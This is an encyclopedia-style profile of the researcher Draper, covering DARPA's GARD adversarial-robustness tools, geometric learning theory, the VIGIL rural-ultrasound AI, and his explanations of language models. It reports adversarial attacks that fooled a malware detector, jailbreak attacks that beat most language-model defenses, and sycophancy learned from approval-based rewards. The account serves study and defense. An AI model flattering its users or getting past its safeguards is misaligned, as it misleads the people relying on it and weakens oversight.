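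The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of attacks and defenses for people who build AI systems. IBM developed it before GARD, and Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the program "made it better". Armory is a testbed for people who evaluate AI systems, including ones bought from outside suppliers. A tester chooses a defense and a scenario, and Armory runs attacks from ART against that defense, using datasets and scenarios from MITRE. The tester can vary the scenario to see whether the defense still holds.

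DARPA (2021) described two more resources for this work when it released the collection. APRICOT is a dataset for testing object-detection programs against adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker places in a real scene. Google Research supplied "test dummies", defenses that represent common ideas and that its researchers knew to be broken. Developers often believed a defense would work against many attacks, then found that a small variation defeated it. They could learn to find such faults in their own work by analyzing the dummies.

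### Draper's case for open defenses

Draper thought defending AI was urgent mainly because it was coming into use where failure can kill. He told the Open Source Initiative that a bad movie recommendation is an inconvenience, but disabled brakes are "a completely different story". He imagined an adversary causing crashes throughout a city full of self-driving cars without touching a military target, so he wanted defenses in civilian products as well as military ones. He also drew a lesson from the internet, which engineers built before thinking much about malicious users, and which security teams have been catching up to protect ever since.

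The argument depends on future harm. Draper acknowledged to Federal News Network that MITRE's list of known attacks was short and that most were mischief. A sticker on a sign affects only the cars that pass it. For the citywide scenario, an attacker would have to find a weakness that many cars share and a way to exploit it in all of them at once. Poisoned training data is one possibility.

His account of how quickly the threat developed is less reliable. He dated the first papers to around 2015 and said that by 2017 malware writers had fooled a company's AI detector and attacked its customers. The transcript calls the company "Syvance", evidently meaning Cylance. His date for the papers is close. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations*, credit the fast gradient sign method to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow's team, but Jamil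 and colleagues cite 2014 work on adversarial changes to images. Computer scientists had also been studying how spammers evade learned filters for about a decade before that.

In the best-documented Cylance case, from July 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that adding text from a video game to malicious files could make Cylance's detector accept them as safe. The demonstration came five months after DARPA announced GARD. Draper may have been thinking of an earlier incident, but this one does not support his claim that criminals were using such attacks within two years of the first papers.

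Draper defended releasing the tools openly by comparing the field with cryptography, where specialists publish their methods and invite others to break them. Although a library of attacks also helps attackers, defenders probably had more to gain from having ART's contents in one place, since most of them were already in published research. Draper added that countries and companies constantly use each other's software, so protecting only American products would leave security gaps. He also thought open source suited free societies, which he believed do well when individuals have power.

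He expected new attacks to defeat any defense, so researchers would have to keep responding, as they do in computer security. He hoped that if all developers used ART's interfaces, they could get a new defense as soon as someone had written it. This was more modest than the word "guaranteeing" in the program's name suggests, and more modest than the program's second aim, a theory that would protect against every possible attack.

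Later research supports his caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defenses for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. By tailoring their attacks to each defense, they got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

Many of those attacks were jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a chatbot into giving help that it should refuse. Draper said in 2023 that GARD dealt with systems that an adversary breaks, while the harmful use of a system that works as intended was a matter for ethics and policy. That distinction is clear for a stop sign, but jailbreaks complicate it because the user breaks the system in order to misuse it.

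Draper said that DARPA's funding for GARD would end in 2024 and that he expected IBM to continue with ART and Two Six Technologies with Armory. ART had by then become a "graduated" project of the Linux Foundation's AI organization, a status that recognized its activity and growing use. According to Matt Turek, deputy director of Draper's former office, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also received some of GARD's tools and can adapt them for military use (The Debrief, *DARPA Unveils New GARD Program*).

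### The missing theory

Draper thought the practice of defending AI had moved ahead of the theory. In encryption, he said, specialists can relate the length of a key to the security it provides. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker would have to try. Adversarial AI had no such measure. For some networks, mathematicians can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the answer, but these proofs usually cover narrowly defined changes, which may not include a sticker on a sign.

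GoL, the other program Draper created, was meant to supply some of the theory. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts Geometries of Learning (GoL) funding opp* sets out the reasoning. A photograph of 3,000 pixels is a point in a space with 3,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like random noise, and natural images occupy a tiny part of it. The program's hypothesis was that the images of one object form a manifold, a smooth surface within the larger space. As a cat turns its head, its picture moves along the surface.

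A neural network has to give an answer for every point in the space, including the noise, which may make it vulnerable. If researchers knew where the surface was, they might be able to confine the network to it. A picture's position on the surface could also reveal the object's pose or lighting, and gaps in the surface would show where the network needed more training images. DARPA limited each award to $1 million. Colorado State had a $1 million DARPA project on the geometry of learning, led by the mathematician Michael Kirby, according to SoS-VO's *CSU Researchers Funded by DARPA to Demystify Neural Networks, Improve Cybersecurity*.

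Before he left for DARPA, Draper had helped establish that a fixed matrix can translate one network's features into another's. Jamil, Kirby and colleagues used GoL funding to extend this finding. They trained a simple classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones by their features in a network called ResNet-152, then translated other networks' features into ResNet-152's and applied the same classifier. On ImageNet, its scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

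One detector might therefore protect many networks. But it did better on the attack that altered the images most, and people are least likely to notice subtle changes. The attacks in the experiment also targeted only the networks that classify the images, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool it too.

Gong, Turaga and colleagues (2025), in *Geometries of learning*, introduced a collection of 12 papers on the subject, including their own introduction, and thanked Draper for his "vision and leadership". They still called the theory of deep networks "under-explored" and thought this gap was holding back the networks' use where safety is critical. They proposed, among other next steps, applying the geometric methods to larger networks, including transformers.

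## Return to Colorado State and public views on AI, 2023–2026

Draper became chair of computer science at Colorado State in 2023. In an interview for the university's *Welcoming the new Chair of the Department of Computer Science*, he said that DARPA had given him the chance to visit computer science departments and companies all over the country, and that he hoped to bring their best practices back to Colorado State. He also thought computing had become a core part of many other disciplines, so the department was considering a program called "Computing for Creatives", either as a concentration or as part of a new Bachelor of Arts. His research has since moved toward rural medicine.

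Draper lists terms as vice chair (2023–2024) and chair (2024–2025) of the Information Science and Technology (ISAT) group, in which outside researchers advise DARPA. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, runs the group for the DARPA office where Draper used to work. In August 2026, Colorado State University's *Current Computer Science Faculty and Staff* still listed him as professor and department chair.

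### VIGIL

VIGIL, short for Vectors of Intelligent Guidance in Long-Reach Rural Healthcare, is an AI system that guides medical workers through procedures outside their specialty. Jason Corso of the University of Michigan leads the project. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency modeled on DARPA, funds it through the PARADIGM program, which aims to put hospital services into trucks that can reach rural patients. Other PARADIGM teams are working on the vehicle, a small CT scanner and the links between sources of patient data. Michigan's award is worth up to $25 million over five years, depending on contractual milestones.

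Draper describes the problem as medicine's "thirst for labor". A city hospital has separate ultrasound technicians for legs, hearts and obstetrics, as well as X-ray technicians, CT technicians and people who draw blood. A truck can carry much of their equipment but not a dozen specialists, even if a rural service could hire them. VIGIL is meant to let one generalist perform whichever procedure the patient needs. Draper had promoted this kind of upskilling through PTG, and Corso's group had worked on similar guidance before.

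*AI-equipped rigs bring hospital-level care to rural Mich. patients* (Chambers, 2026) describes a demonstration of a heart ultrasound. Colored lights projected onto the patient's body show the nurse where to begin. Once the probe is in place, a screen shows the heart in four colored parts and marks where the ultrasound is making contact. The nurse then follows its directions to turn the probe left, right, up or down until the scan covers the intended area. The developers plan to give spoken guidance through an earpiece so that the whole room does not hear it.

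According to the University of Michigan's *Bridging gaps in rural health care with AI-powered mobile clinics* (2025), the assistant should also recognize when something unexpected has happened and adjust its instructions. It may also learn to change how it gives information if the patient's condition worsens and the worker becomes stressed. The assistant has to run inside the truck because rural internet connections are unreliable. Corso told Chambers that the team is trying to match the abilities of AI models in large data centers on a single workstation that draws two to four kilowatts.

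Four Colorado State researchers are on the technical team. Michigan Today's *The AI agent will see you now* lists Draper and Nathaniel Blanchard for computer vision, Nikhil Krishnaswamy for language and Sarath Sreedharan for AI in physical systems. The vision software may have to follow the steps of a procedure and notice any that are missed. Rhoten explains in *CSU leads AI development for use in mobile, rural health clinic* that if a doctor has not washed their hands, for example, the system could prompt them before treatment starts. The cramped truck limits where the team can put cameras, which makes this harder.

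By spring 2026, VIGIL could guide a scan for blood clots in the leg, a heart ultrasound and patient positioning for an X-ray. Chambers gives no success rates for these tasks, and the patient in the demonstration was a team member. Nine vehicles were due to start operating in Michigan, North Carolina and Utah in December. In August a hospital in Michigan's Upper Peninsula joined PARADIGM, and its part in the first phase included community listening sessions, according to The Mining Journal's *Local hospital selected to help pioneer new model for rural healthcare* (2026).

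Andrea Wendling, who directs rural medicine at Michigan State University's medical school and practices in northern Michigan, told Chambers that a mobile clinic could help if it supplied missing services through patients' existing doctors, but could weaken local hospitals if it competed with them. She also said that the care her patients lack is mostly less technological, and that they need rheumatologists and neurologists. Draper and Wendling both see a shortage of people, but in different roles. VIGIL could help a nurse capture a good image of a heart, but a region without a cardiologist would still need someone to treat what the image reveals.

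### How patients judge a technician who uses AI

Draper co-authored *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), a PARADIGM-funded study of trust. The team recruited 166 people online and asked them to imagine having a leg ultrasound for a suspected blood clot. Each person watched one of six versions of a video. The technician made either two errors or none, and checked the scan at two points by looking in a reference book, by asking an AI, or with an AI that monitored the scan and spoke up unprompted. The AI was always right, and the scan always ended successfully.

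The team combined the results with those of 157 people from an earlier study of academic advising. In the combined data, people who saw errors gave the human expert lower ratings on all eight measures, including expertise, integrity and willingness to use the same person again. Their trust in the AI did not change detectably. The method of checking affected how expert the technician seemed, but the team found no such effect for academic advisors. These are the average expertise ratings on a seven-point scale:

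| Method of checking | Ultrasound technician | Academic advisor |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.61 | 5.87 |
| Expert asks the AI | 4.99 | 5.67 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.71 | 5.73 |

For the technician, automatic monitoring scored 1.11 points higher than working without AI (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.58) and 0.72 points higher than asking the AI (0.25 to 1.20). The difference between asking the AI and using the book was small enough to be due to chance.

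Kim and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of automatic oversight in medicine. But the technician without AI stopped twice to consult a book, so automatic monitoring was the only version in which the technician never visibly looked for help. People may have rated the technician lower for seeking help, whether from a book or an AI. A few people wrote that asking the AI suggested inexperience, which fits this explanation, although others considered it careful.

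In either case, the ratings rose although the technician's skill did not change. Designers could therefore make patients more confident in a service without improving it. The study also did not test VIGIL's central claim, because nobody performed a real scan or saw the AI give a wrong instruction.

### Regulation

Draper gave his views on regulation in the 2023 Open Source Initiative podcast, while he was still at DARPA. The podcast's notes describe speakers' views as personal. He said he was not well qualified to judge draft policies. He mainly argued that policymakers cannot write sensible rules without knowing how large the risks are and how well developers can defend against them.

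Defenses usually make a system less accurate, so a regulator needs to know how much accuracy the system loses and how much protection it gains. A non-critical system may need only modest defenses, while one that controls a car needs the best available. Draper hoped that Armory, GARD's testbed, would supply these measurements. He also thought insurers had a stake, since they might have to pay when someone attacks a vulnerable self-driving car. But he did not want "so many regulations on that we can't use AI", and he admitted he did not know where the "policy sweet spot" was.

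Measuring risk before setting detailed limits is sensible, but a testbed can measure only part of it. If known attacks defeat a system 5% of the time, a new attack may still defeat it far more often. Without a theory of how bad attacks can get, regulators who wait for a full measurement might wait indefinitely. Insurers face a similar problem because they normally set prices from past claims, and there have been few attacks on cars.

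Rules can also create demand for measurement. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to protect them against poisoned data and adversarial inputs, but methods for measuring that protection are still immature.

### Work and the pace of change

Draper has consistently said that AI should help people do more. In the podcast, he described most of his DARPA work as using AI to make people "better, stronger, smarter, more capable", and said he was interested in improving people rather than replacing them. That August, Colorado State University's *CSU researchers examine the future of artificial intelligence* (2023) summarized an interview in which he said he expected AI to bring drawbacks as well as benefits, and described his work on applications to help people live longer, healthier and more satisfying lives. Colorado State University reported that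 at a campus AI event on March 28, 2024, he again argued for using AI to augment people.

The distinction between helping workers and replacing them is hard to maintain with VIGIL, which lets one generalist do work that a hospital divides among many specialists. Nobody loses a job in a town that has no ultrasound technician, but a manager at a city hospital could use the same software to employ fewer technicians. The effect on jobs therefore depends on employers' decisions as well as the designers' intentions.

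Draper said in the podcast that AI had reached a "tipping point" after decades of alternating enthusiasm and disappointment. He credited deep neural networks, processors fast enough to train them at scale, and the data available on the internet. At the 2024 campus event, he told staff and faculty to expect revolutions in AI "not in decades, but in years and months". Events have since supported this forecast. In 2025, general-purpose language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, the forecast was easy to meet because he did not say what would count as a revolution.

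### Explaining language models to newcomers

In November 2025, Draper gave *Demystifying AI*, a short introduction for newcomers. The energy research organization GTI Energy hosts the slides. Draper compares a language model to someone solving a sequence puzzle, who sees 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and answers 13. The model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats until it predicts a special token that means "stop".

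His example is a version of Meta's Llama with 32,000 possible tokens, room for 4,096 tokens of text, and 7 billion weights. He writes that the weights reflect how strongly tokens relate to each other at various distances in the training data. He concludes that "the magic is in the co-occurrences", meaning which words appear near each other.

This is a fair account of where the initial training signal comes from, but a poor account of what the model learns. The model in the example is too small to store a simple table of co-occurrences. There are 32,000 × 32,000, or about a billion, ordered pairs of tokens. A separate entry for each pair at each of 4,095 distances would take about 4.2 trillion numbers, 600 times as many as the model has weights. The model has to learn regularities instead.

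A transformer, the type of network used in Llama, also works out afresh how tokens relate in each new text. In simplified form, the score that decides how much token *i* draws on token *j* is

score(*i*, *j*) = (W_Q *h*ᵢ) · (W_K *h*ⱼ) / √*d*

Here *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are lists of numbers representing the two tokens, W_Q and W_K are grids of learned weights, and *d* is the length of the lists being compared. The weights stay fixed after training, but after the first layer the lists representing the tokens also depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" can relate to "deposit" differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

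Experiments have found structure inside models that goes well beyond word association. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how a language model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with one representing California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

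Draper's puzzle illustrates the difference. A model could complete 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 from memory, because the sequence appears all over the internet. To continue 2, 7, 9, 16, 25 with 41, it would probably need the rule that each number is the sum of the previous two. A newcomer who thinks only of co-occurrence would underestimate models by expecting them to fail on the second sequence. The simplification also leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people like or that pass an automated check.

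### What goes wrong with AI

The later stages of training affect sycophancy, one of four weaknesses of AI that Draper lists in the slides. A sycophantic model gives users the answer they want, whether or not it is correct. Draper calls this an alignment problem, which is a failure to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model rewarded for their approval can learn to flatter them instead of giving good answers as intended.

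A model hallucinates when it invents a false answer. Draper writes that models "will always respond with something" and invent whatever information they lack. This is too strong, since a model can also reply "I don't know". Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual scoring of tests discourages that reply. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing has the higher expected score. Draper mentions retrieval-augmented generation as a form of self-checking that helps. More exactly, it gives the model relevant documents to use in its answer, though the model can still misread them.

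He also says that models are just as confident in hallucinated answers as in real ones. That is often true of their tone, but a model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to whether an answer is correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but less closely after later stages. The last weakness he lists is bias, which a model can absorb from its training data without its developers or users noticing.

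Draper gives as much attention to human error, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. His example is a driver following Google Maps toward a bridge that is out. He also asks who is liable if a self-driving car kills someone. He leaves the legal question open but says a person must be "in the loop", meaning empowered, alert and willing to step in. His third concern is that if AI takes over entry-level tasks, fewer beginners will learn on the job and experts will become scarce.

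These problems make each other worse. Supervisors who trust the machine too much will not step in, and those who never learned the job may not know when they should. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. They judged about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the most experienced group judged about 45% correctly and the least experienced about 20%. VIGIL's users will be generalists doing unfamiliar procedures, so they may struggle to catch its mistakes.

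In the podcast, one host also asked Draper about the damage that "unleashed AI" could do, and he replied that this was a question for policy experts rather than for GARD. When the other host brought up science fiction about machines taking over, Draper said that machines could also be "wonderful partners" and that there were both risks and opportunities. He did not say in either answer whether he thought AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and he did not raise the subject in the 2025 slides.
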